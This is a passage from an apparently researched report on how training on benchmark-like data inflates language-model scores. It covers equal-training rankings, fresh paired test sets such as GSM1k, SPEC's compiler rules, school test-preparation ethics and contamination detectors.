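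Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice data didn't match these tests well enough. Every MMLU-Pro question has ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When they cut the options to four, the remaining lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant, which supports their explanation. For MATH, they point to its heavier use of equation formatting, but they didn't test this. Newer models may also be better at difficult mathematics, and practice on easier problems may not have made up the difference.

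### Ranking models after equal training

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training data for five passes, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and then ranked the models on each test. If a benchmark measures something general, its ranking should resemble the rankings on other benchmarks.

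They measured the resemblance with Kendall's τ. To calculate it, take every pair of models and check whether two benchmarks put them in the same order. Then, leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The average τ was 0.52 without the extra training and 0.76 with it, so the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks ranked in opposite orders fell from about 24% to 12%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Among the mathematics tests, which one would expect to agree anyway, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

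Fine-tuning might have created this agreement by giving the models a new common trait. To test this, the researchers measured how well each model predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. For base models, this measure predicted the later rankings well even though it was taken before any fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. The fine-tuning seems to have brought out differences that already existed. For models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions, the figure was only 0.51.

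But agreement alone does not show that the adjusted rankings are right for every purpose. Equal training in medicine could erase the lead of a model whose developer had spent months teaching it medicine, and a hospital might have good reason to want that model. The researchers accept a version of this point and say ordinary testing is the better guide to how a model will perform as it is. They still recommend equal training as a default part of benchmarking.

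The method also can't be used on many of the tests and models that matter most. Each benchmark in the study had at least 1,000 training examples, but many newer ones have no training set. Evaluators can fine-tune open models, but some companies don't readily allow fine-tuning of theirs. The study's 61 models had at most 14 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model of the kind that now leads most benchmarks.

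### Newer reasoning models

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to models trained for mathematical reasoning. They first tested how much the result of equal training depends on the data by fine-tuning one small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections in turn. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points, so an evaluator could change the outcome of a comparison by choosing different practice data.

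Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practises on that question by reinforcement learning, which teaches it the form of the task. It then attempts the benchmark's questions many times without seeing the answers, and training rewards the answer it gives most often to each one. Choosing a different starting question changed accuracy on MATH-500 by less than one point.

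In their developers' papers, the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After Wang and Heckel put all the models through the new procedure, the average lead almost disappeared. A version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, kept a consistent lead. Equal practice therefore doesn't remove all differences between models, and this version may have learned something from the stronger model that practice alone does not provide.

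The choice of Qwen2.5 makes the disappearing gap harder to interpret, because Wu and colleagues found that the model had probably memorised much of MATH-500. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes such contamination as a substantial confounder in early research on Qwen models. Wang and Heckel train on the benchmark's questions, so the base model may have caught up partly by getting better at retrieving memorised answers. They found that models improved about as much on the half of MATH-500 they had kept out of training, but this wouldn't rule out retrieval if the original model had already memorised items from both halves. They report similar results on other mathematics tests and for Llama models, so retrieval is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

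The evidence on the most recent commercial-scale models concerns particular tasks more than formats. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes MaxxBench, a test in which strong performance on familiar benchmark tasks dropped sharply after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. A model that had learned only the general form of the task should cope with such changes, so this looks more like overfitting to individual tasks. The same paper reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro, when asked to list its instructions for a music exercise, included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden test, and giving all models equal practice can't correct for that kind of knowledge.

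### When every developer practises

Competition pushes developers to prepare in the same way, and this affects some conclusions drawn from a score differently from others. The table shows two invented developers over four generations of models. Skill is the share of new problems a model can solve, and practice adds the same number of points to both developers' scores.

| Generation | Skill of A | Skill of B | Points from practice | Score of A | Score of B |
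|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 55 | 0 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 52 | 57 | 8 | 60 | 65 |
| 3 | 54 | 59 | 16 | 70 | 75 |
| 4 | 56 | 61 | 16 | 72 | 77 |

B is five points ahead in every generation, so the ranking is correct. But between the first generation and the third, both scores rise by 20 points while skill rises by 4. By the fourth generation, more practice no longer raises scores, so the trend is accurate again, although each score is still 16 points too high.

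The scores are too high in this example because the practice taught only habits that help on the test. If the practice had instead removed an unfair handicap, the early scores would be too low and the later ones about right. The trend would still be misleading because part of the rise would come from a change in how well the test measures the models.

Developers have given their models different amounts of practice, which has distorted rankings. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, training 56 models equally on the test's task changed a model's MMLU rank by an average of 4.8 places, and one model moved 16 places. Before the training, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 at the same compute, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same curve of score against compute. Even equal practice preserves a ranking only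 if the models benefit about equally, and a model that already scores close to 100% has little left to gain.

The apparent trend changed more. The researchers drew one line through the older models' best scores at each level of compute and another through the best scores of all the models, then measured the area between the lines. Equal training reduced that area to a sixth of its size on MMLU and about a fifth on GSM8K. However, this measures progress per unit of training compute, so it leaves out the benefit to users of smaller models. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B with similar training compute, but it has about a ninth of the parameters and is much cheaper to run.

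Practice also changes the scale at which an ability seems to appear. Without it, the older models began to do better than guessing on MMLU at about 10²² operations of pretraining compute, roughly the amount used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. After 64,000 practice questions, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly the amount used for the 410-million-parameter version. The smaller models had mainly lacked practice at choosing between lettered options, so testing them only without practice could make them seem to lack the relevant knowledge.

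## Training the underlying skill, and rival rules for where the line falls

A developer can answer almost any suspicion about a score by claiming that its model has learned the underlying skill. Testing that claim requires a definition of the skill that doesn't rely on the benchmark, which is difficult to write when the benchmark is the only measure everyone accepts.

### Defining a skill by where the gains should appear

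Education researchers have long distinguished what a test contains from what people conclude from it. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, calls the intended conclusion the "target of inference". He imagines an employer near Washington who hires people from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia, when the three have different school standards. The employer expects the same mathematical competence from everyone and wants to know whether they can use it in whatever form the job requires.

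We can similarly define an underlying skill as the range of tasks on which a model should improve if the claim based on its score is true. The description of this range needs to be clear enough for a stranger to write new tasks from it, but it doesn't require a second benchmark. For the school word problems, the range might include invoices, timetables and recipes in any wording and answer format, but exclude geometry. If a developer can't name any task outside the benchmark on which its model should have improved, its claim is only about the benchmark.

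The developer has to state the range before it sees the results. Otherwise, it can define the skill afterwards as whatever improved. Readers of the same score may also care about different ranges. A gain confined to school problems is enough to matter to a tutoring company, but an accounting firm can conclude very little from it.

Koretz's examples from New York's state tests show how narrowly a test can cover a standard. One eighth-grade standard covered using percentages to calculate tax, interest, sale prices and commission. Over five years, 11 of the 12 test items on it gave a base amount and a percentage and asked for the product, or for the base plus or minus the product. A pupil who had practised only these forms could answer all 11 and still be unable to work out the original price of a coat that costs $60 after a 20% discount.

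Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, proposed a way to separate meaningful gains from inflated ones. It treats a score as a composite of many elements of performance. Each element has a test weight, which is how much it affects the score, and an inference weight, which is how much it matters to the conclusion. If both composites are simple weighted sums, then

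inflation = Σ (test weight − inference weight) × gain

where the sum runs over all the elements. Suppose a developer claims that its model is better at everyday arithmetic, and training has the following effects.

| Element | Test weight | Inference weight | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying rates | 0.7 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Percentages | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ending with a bare number | 0.2 | 0 | 30 |

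The score rises by 13 points and the skill by 5, so inflation is 8 points. Two of these come from what Koretz calls reallocation, which is shifting effort towards content the test emphasises and away from other content that matters. The other six come from coaching, which is preparation for narrow and often incidental features of the test.

With reallocation, the score for each element can be accurate, and the total misleads only because it gives the neglected elements too little weight. In an Apple experiment that chose web text to match ten benchmarks, scores on the other benchmarks fell, which fits this pattern. Coaching can also make the score for a single element misleading. When New York tested scientific notation, four of five items asked for the largest of four numbers. A pupil could pick the biggest exponent, then the biggest coefficient, without knowing what either meant.

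### Five rules and four hard cases

People who want to separate legitimate training from the corrupting kind could adopt any of these rules.

- **Source.** Training is legitimate if none of the material comes from the test's items.
- **Text overlap.** It is legitimate if no training document shares a long run of words with an item.
- **Purpose.** It is legitimate if the developer did not choose it to raise the score on this benchmark.
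- **Transfer.** It is legitimate if the gain also appears on other tasks within the skill.
- **Parity.** It is legitimate if every developer may do the same and each discloses what it did.

All five rules treat the easy cases roughly as expected, so it is more useful to compare them on four hard ones. In the first, an algebra exercise asks how many people a service carries if it plans n trips with p people on each and cancels k trips. The answer, (n − k)p, solves the ferry problem and all its variants. In the second, a team lists a benchmark's topics and commissions a textbook chapter on exactly those topics. In the third, a team trains on questions that the benchmark's makers published for training. In the fourth, a laboratory whose model did badly on a spreadsheet benchmark buys a spreadsheet environment from a firm that has used none of the benchmark's items.

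| Case | Source | Text overlap | Purpose | Transfer | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General problem | Allowed, if its writer didn't start from the item | Allowed | Depends why the team included it | Allowed if problems with other structures improve | Allowed if disclosed |
| Textbook chapter | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed if the topics improve in other styles of question | Allowed if disclosed |
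| Public training split | Allowed | Allowed, unless items share stock wording | Forbidden if chosen for the score | Allowed if other mathematics tests improve | Allowed if disclosed |
| Bought environment | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed if work in other spreadsheet software improves | Allowed if rivals can buy it too |

The source and overlap rules allow nearly everything in the table, so they do little to settle the cases that people dispute, but developers can apply them before training. The source rule is better because it forbids reworded items that an overlap filter would miss. However, it makes legitimacy depend on a document's history. If one author wrote the algebra exercise from imagination and another derived it from the ferry problem, the rule would treat two identical texts differently, although they would have the same effect on a model.

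Spiesberger and colleagues avoid this oddity by counting a more general problem as a duplicate no matter who wrote it, but a ban based on their definition would require developers to remove much of an algebra course.

The purpose rule errs in the opposite direction by forbidding the chapter and the environment even if the model learns everything in them. People build benchmarks partly to find out what models do badly, and a developer that finds a weakness should be free to correct it. A softer version would let a developer target the weakness but not the score. That distinction is sensible, but a developer could buy the same spreadsheet tasks for either purpose, and outsiders can rarely tell which one it had. The rule also allows accidental contamination.

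### Test preparation in schools

American educators argued about similar cases in the 1980s, as states began to judge schools by test scores. Mehrens (1989), in *Preparing Students To Take Standardized Achievement Tests*, describes a scale of seven practices that he and Kaminski had proposed. The table pairs each practice with a rough counterpart in AI training.

| Point | Practice in schools | Rough AI counterpart |
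|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teaching the district's objectives without reference to those in the tests | General practice in arithmetic |
| 2 | Teaching test-taking skills | Practice in answer formats |
| 3 | Teaching objectives found by looking at a variety of tests | Choosing data after looking at many benchmarks |
| 4 | Teaching objectives that match the coming test | The commissioned textbook chapter |
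| 5 | The same, in the test's own format | Benchmark-shaped data |
| 6 | Practice on a published parallel form of the test | The public training split |
| 7 | Practice on the test itself | Training on test items |

Mehrens and Kaminski considered point 1 always ethical, point 2 usually ethical, and points 6 and 7 never ethical. They placed the line between points 3 and 5, depending on what people want to infer from the scores. For most purposes Mehrens put it between 3 and 4, because parents who want to know how their children will do in another school next year need to know about more than the objectives of one test.

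Mehrens objects to the step from 3 to 4 because objectives taken from one test cover too little of the subject. This is a concern about transfer, although the step resembles a purpose rule because it depends on where the teacher looked for objectives. By Mehrens's reasoning, the laboratory that bought the spreadsheet environment would have a better case if several unrelated benchmarks had revealed the weakness.

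Popham, in *Appropriateness of Teachers' Test-Preparation Practices* (1991), judges test preparation by two standards. Professional ethics rules out theft and cheating. Educational defensibility requires any preparation that raises scores to raise mastery of the subject too. This second standard is a transfer rule, and it permits preparation that includes the test's own content if the teacher presents it in several formats. If the test sets out subtraction problems in vertical columns, Popham approves of practice with columns, rows and stories, but not with columns alone. He thinks pupils who see only one format are less likely to generalise what they learn.

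Practice in a single format can meet Popham's ethical standard but fail his educational one, much as a developer can act honestly and still publish a misleading score. Popham also rejects commercial materials built mainly from newly written parallel forms of a current test, which closely resemble synthetic problems written to imitate a benchmark.

Many educators did not share his view. Popham surveyed 172 teachers, administrators and school board members at three workshops, and between 52% and 83% of each group approved of practicing only in the test's format. Between 6% and 36% approved of practicing with items copied from the current test. Workshop participants are not a representative sample, but the spread suggests that professional custom would not have settled where to draw the line.

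Researchers checked whether gains were real by comparing trends on the state's high-stakes test with trends on an audit test that schools had less reason to prepare for. Kentucky suited this comparison unusually well. In the early 1990s it introduced a test with rewards and sanctions for schools, and its legislature required the test to reflect the frameworks of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test. According to Koretz, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years on the state test and not at all on NAEP. After three years, gains in mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

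Kentucky's test used mainly written answers and practical tasks, so the problem is not confined to multiple-choice questions. Koretz acknowledges that scores on two tests can diverge for other reasons, such as how closely each test matches the curriculum, but considers inflation likely when the gap is this wide.

Partial transfer is harder to judge. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues found in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* that Texas pupils had improved significantly more than pupils nationally on NAEP's fourth-grade mathematics test, but less than their state scores suggested. The Texas scores would pass a rule that required only some gain to carry over, so a rule meant to detect inflation has to compare the sizes of the gains.

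Teaching differs from training an AI model in several ways. A teacher has a fixed number of hours, so time spent on tested topics is taken from other topics. A developer can add benchmark-shaped data without removing anything, unless its computing budget is fixed, as it was in Apple's experiment. Pupils cannot memorise thousands of items from a few readings. Teachers also have some idea how a lesson carries over to new questions, while in the programming experiment by Zhang and colleagues, how well training carried over depended on whether the model had learned by imitation or by reinforcement. Finally, Popham's objection rests partly on the harm to pupils who miss lessons they needed, whereas a developer that trains on a narrow set of tasks may harm people who rely on the score.

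AI benchmarks are also more predictable than school tests. Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that preparation can inflate scores only if people know something about the coming test, such as its content, format or scoring. Schools learn this from previous years' tests, while AI developers often have the exact test. Even a benchmark that generates new items from one template is still predictable except in its details, and Koretz notes that making items alike reduces random error but leaves scores open to more bias.

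The comparison is least helpful for the public training split. Mehrens and Kaminski would never allow practice on a parallel form, but machine-learning researchers publish training splits so that others can compare learning methods on the same data. If researchers claim that one method learns school word problems better than another, training on the split is part of the experiment. The objection applies only when someone presents the resulting score as a measure of general mathematical ability.

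### SPEC and the compiler that knew the benchmark

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes sets of programs for measuring processor performance. The tester chooses a compiler, which translates each program into machine instructions, and measures how fast the result runs. Compilers also optimise programs to run faster, and a manufacturer could write a compiler that recognises SPEC's programs and speeds up little else.

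SPEC's (2020) rules for its CPU 2017 suites require an optimisation to work correctly and improve performance on a class of programs wider than the benchmark. The vendor must recommend the optimisation for such a class, document it and support it. SPEC admits that the exact line between legitimate and benchmark-specific optimisations is sometimes hard to draw.

SPEC enforced the rule against a version of Intel's compiler. In a note on one affected result, SPEC (2023) explains that the compiler used prior knowledge of the code and data in a benchmark called xalancbmk to perform an optimisation with "narrow applicability". According to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*, more than 2,600 results carry the note. SPEC keeps them in its database as a historical record but will publish no more results that use the optimisation.

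SPEC's rules for its 2026 suites are more precise. They ban any "benchmark special", a method tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that it does not reasonably apply to independent software. A method counts as one if it recognises the program by name, if the compiler contains parts of the program, or if it depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. It does not count as one if it speeds up at least one piece of real-world code by more than 1.75%. That code must be independently written and not designed to resemble the benchmark. The tester measures the speedup by comparing the median of ten runs with the method switched on to the median of ten with it off.

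SPEC has combined a source rule with a transfer rule. When the two conflict, or neither settles the case, it judges by indicators such as whether the method helps significantly different programs and whether a community-maintained compiler has adopted it. This approach suits the algebra exercise well. The exercise would pass the source rule because its information is available from any textbook, and a laboratory could then check whether performance on independent word problems improves.

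The analogy is weaker for measuring the effect. An engineer can switch off one optimisation and run the programs again, but a developer who wants to test the effect of one dataset has to train a second model without it. This is practical for a small fine-tuning set but very expensive for anything mixed into pretraining. SPEC also requires testers to disclose the conditions behind a result and to let it review the source code of any program used to defend an optimisation. AI developers rarely give outsiders comparable access to their training data.

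SPEC's threshold would also be far too lenient for AI. Training on a thousand leaked word problems would probably raise a model's score slightly on some other arithmetic test, and that small gain on one independent task would be enough to excuse the leak. Compilers are different because SPEC judges one optimisation at a time, and if an optimisation speeds up independent code, its mechanism is general. Training material has no such natural unit, because the same problems can teach a model both some arithmetic and the answers to those problems.

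A transfer rule for AI therefore has to compare the sizes of the gains, as in the Texas case. If training in the spreadsheet environment adds 20 points to the benchmark score but only 4 on independent tasks of similar difficulty, the model learned something useful, though less than the benchmark gain suggests. The independent tasks also have to differ in content from the benchmark, since the rise on HumanEval after training on MBPP duplicates may have come from overlap between the two tests.

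SPEC makes an exception for experiments to find the best compiler settings, which it does not count as use of forbidden information. Such an exception would matter a great deal in AI, where the corresponding practice is to try many data mixtures or checkpoints and keep whichever scores best.

### Parity and disclosure

SPEC handles tuning of that kind largely by holding testers to the same rules. It defines two scores. For the "base" score, the tester must use the same set of optimisations for every program in a suite. For the optional "peak" score, the tester may choose the best optimisations for each program. Readers can therefore see performance with and without individual tuning. AI developers could similarly publish one score from before any benchmark-specific preparation and another from after it, although with a large pretraining corpus it may be hard to say when the preparation began.

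Parity is useful mainly for rankings. Koretz accepts that equal score inflation would not bias comparisons between teachers, but reports that inflation varies systematically with the characteristics of schools and pupils. AI models also benefit unequally from the same exposure. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, the smallest and weakest model scored highest after all the models had trained on the same copies of the test.

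Access is another difficulty, because a rule that everyone may buy the spreadsheet environment means little if one laboratory has bought exclusive rights. Parity also doesn't help a reader who wants to know how good a single model is. If every developer trained on the benchmark's test items and disclosed it, nobody would have deceived anyone, but a score of 95% would show only that the model had seen the answers.

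### If developers train on every common task

A more radical objection to all of these rules is that benchmark-specific learning may do no harm, because developers can train on every kind of task that people want done.

1. Users want a model to do well on the tasks they actually give it.
2. Nearly all of those tasks belong to common kinds that a developer can identify.
3. The developer can obtain examples and a reliable grader for each kind.
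4. A model trained on enough examples of one kind will handle new examples of that kind, even if it learns nothing that helps with other kinds.

If all four hold, a model that has learned each kind separately is about as useful as one with a general skill, and it shouldn't matter that a gain doesn't extend beyond the benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this objection to their own work and accept that it has merit, conceding that the practical success of language models may show that worries about generalisation matter less than they suppose.

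Education has a modest version of the same idea. ASCD's *Teaching to the Test* describes a test that uses some of 500 designated words to estimate how many of the 500 a pupil knows. Teaching only the tested words would ruin that estimate, but nobody could object to teaching all 500. Koretz quotes a similar proposal by Hanushek for a bank of questions large enough to cover all the relevant material. Schools could publish the questions in advance, because preparing for them would amount to learning the subject. Koretz replies that somebody must first work out how much and in what ways the questions need to vary, and that his field had given this little attention.

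The first premise is reasonable for most customers. The second is true of many single requests but less often of long jobs. If the developer has covered the kinds of step that make up 95% of the steps in some type of work, and the steps are independent, a 20-step job has only a 36% chance of containing only familiar steps.

Cost is a smaller obstacle to the third premise than grading. Building 1,000 training tasks for each of 10,000 kinds of work would cost $2 billion at $200 a task, the bottom of the range that Barber and Denain report. That is roughly twice what Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on environments in a single year. A program can grade a sum or a piece of code, but it can't as easily grade whether a negotiation went well or a business plan was sound.

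Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how narrowly a "kind" is defined. Training on some MuSR mysteries helped with others from the same generator, as the premise requires. But supervised fine-tuning on programming problems did not help with the same problems when the story was changed, and by that standard each story is a separate kind. Defining kinds more narrowly leaves more of them to cover, which makes the second premise less believable.

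Even someone who grants all four premises has shown only that the model is useful, and not that its score is informative about tasks outside its training. Let c be the share of a user's tasks that belong to kinds the model has practised, s its success rate on those, and u its success rate on the rest. Then

overall success = c × s + (1 − c) × u

A benchmark made of practised kinds of task estimates s, the success rate on those kinds. It gives no information about u, the success rate on unpractised kinds, unless skill carries over between kinds, which the objection does not assume. Suppose two models both have s = 90%, but u is 30% for one and 70% for the other. They get the same benchmark score. If c, the share of a user's tasks that are of practised kinds, is 80%, the models succeed on 78% and 86% of the user's tasks, so the choice between them matters little. For a user with c = 40%, such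 as a scientist whose problems are mostly new, the figures are 54% and 78%.

Spiesberger and colleagues reply that developers who follow this strategy should state openly that they have departed from the usual assumption behind test scores, which is that training and test data are strictly separate. They add that a model may succeed by interpolation, which means combining what it learned from nearby training examples, and that even perfect interpolation may not be equivalent in practice to handling really different kinds of tasks.

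Defenders of the strategy could answer that training on enough different kinds of task eventually produces a general skill. Apple's experiments provide some evidence for this, since targeting a wider range of benchmarks eventually improved results on others too. But defenders who say this can no longer claim that transfer doesn't matter. A developer that relies on this answer is predicting gains on kinds of task it has not trained on, and can test that prediction by having outsiders write such tasks.

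## Score patterns that separate the explanations

New tasks can also help outsiders work out how a model got its score. A developer may say that its model learned the skill while critics suspect that it memorised the test, and nobody can check directly without the training data. But the model's results on reworded items, new items or other tests should differ depending on which explanation is right.

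### What each explanation predicts

The table covers eight explanations of a high score and five comparisons. "Gap" means the model does better on the original or older items than on the comparison items. The fourth comparison measures a new model's gain over its predecessor, and the fifth measures its lead over rivals after all the models have had the same fine-tuning on the type of task in the benchmark.

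| Explanation | Original and reworded items | Original and fresh paired set | Items from before and after the training cutoff | Target and control benchmark | Lead after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on exact copies | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gain mostly on target | Partly remains |
| Training on reworded copies | Little or no gap | Small gap | Small gap | Gain mostly on target | Shrinks |
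| Benchmark-shaped data | No gap | No gap | No gap | Gain mostly on target, unless the data was broad | Shrinks |
| Practice in the answer format | No gap | No gap | No gap | Gain only on tests in that format | Disappears |
| Keeping the checkpoint with the best score | Small gap | Small gap | Small gap | Slightly larger gain on target | Unclear |
| Learning the skill | No gap | No gap | No gap | Gain on both | Remains, unless the fine-tuning teaches the skill |
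| Looking up answers during the test | Gap if rewording hinders the search | Gap | No gap if the newer answers are online too | Gain only where answers are online | Mostly remains |
| Harder comparison items | Gap | Gap | Gap | No prediction | No prediction |

Exact copies of benchmark items are the easiest to recognise. When Spiesberger and colleagues mixed MuSR items into other training data, exact copies produced far larger memorisation gaps than reworded ones. An evaluator who finds a small gap on a fresh paired set therefore can't tell whether the model saw reworded items or none.

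Benchmark-shaped data and format practice are also hard to tell apart, because neither produces a gap in the first three comparisons and both raise scores on the target benchmark more than on a control in another format. Separating them requires a further test, such as asking the same questions in lettered and cloze form, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did.

Comparing scores cannot show whether a developer trained on test items deliberately. It also cannot distinguish training on data modeled on the benchmark from general training in the skill, if that data was broad enough to teach the whole skill.

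Fresh comparison items that are harder than the originals can produce the same score gap as memorisation. An evaluator can correct for the difference in difficulty by testing a second model that can't have seen either set. Suppose model A scores 85% on the original items and 77% on the fresh ones, while model B, whose training ended before anyone published the benchmark, scores 60% and 57%. B's 3-point gap suggests the fresh items are harder, which leaves 5 points of A's gap to explain. This assumes the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when their scores are far apart.

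The correction is especially useful for comparisons by date. A contest's problems may get harder from year to year, and newer items may cover newer topics. The training cutoff can also be unclear, because a developer may add fine-tuning data many months after it stops collecting pretraining text.

### GSM1k

The best-known fresh paired set for language models is probably GSM1k, which the data company Scale AI built in 2024 to check GSM8K. Its design is still worth copying, although developers have since replaced the models it tested. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write new problems without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other annotators then solved the problems without seeing the intended answers,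 and the team discarded any problem on which the answers differed. These and later checks reduced the set from 2,108 problems to 1,375. The team kept 1,205 of them, chosen so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models can fail on large numbers even when they use the right method.

The researchers also checked whether people could tell the two sets apart. Annotators who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen other annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones in 15-minute sessions, so the new set seems no harder. But the spread in their results was about one problem, and 14 people are too few to rule out a small difference.

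The largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 points, though Zhang and colleagues put it at 13 in an early summary. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, did about equally well on both sets, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new one. This is further evidence that the new problems weren't harder.

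Zhang and colleagues then measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger score drops, with a rank correlation of 0.6 (Spearman r² = 0.36). This fits partial memorisation but leaves most of the variation unexplained. A model may also assign the test text a high probability because it was trained on many similar problems.

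Zhang and colleagues doubted that contamination was the full explanation. They suggest that developers may also have collected data similar to the benchmark, or picked the checkpoints that scored best on it. Data that resembles GSM8K only in general ways should help just as much on a well-matched new set, so it can't produce a gap. Similar data could produce one if developers had based their synthetic problems on individual test items, or if GSM1k differs from GSM8K in some way that the checks missed.

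The leading models' small gaps have at least two possible causes. Their developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

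Arithmetic also limits how large a strong model's gap can be. If a model recites the answers to a share m of the items and would otherwise solve a share p, then

gap = m × (1 − p)

A model that has memorised half the items has a gap of 20 points if it would otherwise solve 60% of the test, but only 2.5 points if it would otherwise solve 95%. A small gap in a strong model is therefore poor evidence that the developer kept the test out of the training data, although it shows that the score is close to the model's real level.

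### How large a gap 1,000 items can detect

A gap can also arise because the model happened to be lucky on one set of items. When n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items in the two sets and p₁ and p₂ the model's accuracies, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

For a model that scores about 80% on two sets of 1,000 items, the standard error of the gap is √(0.00016 + 0.00016) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. An observed gap is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, here 3.5 points. But if the true gap were exactly 3.5 points, the observed gap would fall below that threshold half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 5 points.

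| Model's accuracy | Smallest significant gap | True gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 80% | 3.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 95% | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |

Detecting a 2-point gap at 80% accuracy would take about 6,300 items in each set. In the GSM1k study, the small model Phi-2 solved just over half of the new problems and had a 6-point drop, which is about three standard errors and unlikely to be luck. A 2-point drop in a single model would mean very little. If 50 models with no true gap were tested, two or three would probably show a significant one by chance. A consistent pattern across a model family is therefore more convincing than one large drop, though models that answer the same items don't provide independent evidence.

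Comparing original with reworded items is more sensitive than using a fresh paired set, because the evaluator can match each item with its own rewording, while a fresh set matches the original only as a whole. Suppose that after a 1,000-item benchmark is reworded, a model fails 60 items it had solved and solves 30 it had failed. The gap is 3 points with a standard error of 0.9, so it is clearly significant. The same gap between two separate 1,000-item sets at 80% accuracy would not be significant.

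A test of 1,000 items is usually too small to detect the effect of choosing a checkpoint by its score. If a developer tests ten equally good checkpoints on 1,000 items and keeps the best, luck adds about 2 points to a score near 80%, assuming their errors are independent. The real figure is probably lower, because checkpoints from one training run make many of the same mistakes.

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe an audit based on rewording in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*. One copy of a model passed each question to a second copy as completely as it could. In the noisy version, one or more copies first deleted parts of the question, rewrote it and added irrelevant material. If scores were higher in the noisy version, Song, Yan and colleagues inferred that scattered cues had revived a memory of the question. They counted any gain above zero as an anomaly, but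 with only 100 questions, a single lucky answer could produce one. Scores may also rise because several rewritten versions help a model understand a problem it has never seen. Other researchers treat a fall in scores after rewording as the sign of memorisation, so anyone who accepted both rules could find contamination in almost any result.

### Detectors that look inside the model

Some methods look for traces of training in the model itself instead of comparing scores. Many use the probability that the model assigns to each token of a test item, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text from their training data. But short or commonplace text also gets high probabilities, so a high probability alone is weak evidence that the model was trained on the item.

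*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) presents CoDeC, a three-step method that avoids part of this problem by comparing the model with itself.

1. Give the model one item from the benchmark and record the average log-probability of its tokens.
2. Put another item from the same benchmark in front of it and measure the first item again.
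3. Repeat this for the whole benchmark and report the percentage of items whose probability fell.

Adding an example from an unfamiliar benchmark to the prompt usually makes another item from it easier for a model to predict, because the model picks up the benchmark's style. If the model has trained on the benchmark, it has already learned the style, and the extra text can disrupt its recall of the item. CoDeC uses this difference to detect training data. In tests on 13 open models with known training data, it scored a randomly chosen training dataset higher than a randomly chosen unseen one 99.9% of the time. Three older methods did so 76% to 90% of the time.

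That test was easier than a real investigation because the unseen data, such as recent benchmarks and news, was published after the models' training and so differed from the training data in other ways. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on datasets they had chosen, including previously unseen ones, and the scores for those datasets rose above 90%.

CoDeC scores don't show which kind of training took place. Fine-tuning on MMLU questions also gave high scores for MMLU questions that the model had not seen. Zawalski and colleagues consider this a strength, since the method also responds to synthetic data that resembles a benchmark. But it means that a high score could come from training on exact copies, reworded copies or data that only resembles the benchmark. A moderate score is even harder to interpret, because some unseen datasets reach 60%. The researchers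 treat scores above 80% as a warning and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. The method also needs token probabilities, so it is hard to use on a commercial service that returns only text.

Other detectors use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations to separate suspected test items from reference items that the model probably hasn't seen. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, objects that the probe will use any difference between the two sets. Sets from different years differ in topic and style, and on some popular test collections a classifier can separate them without using the model. According to research that Braun reviews, tests based on token probabilities do barely better than chance when the two sets are alike.

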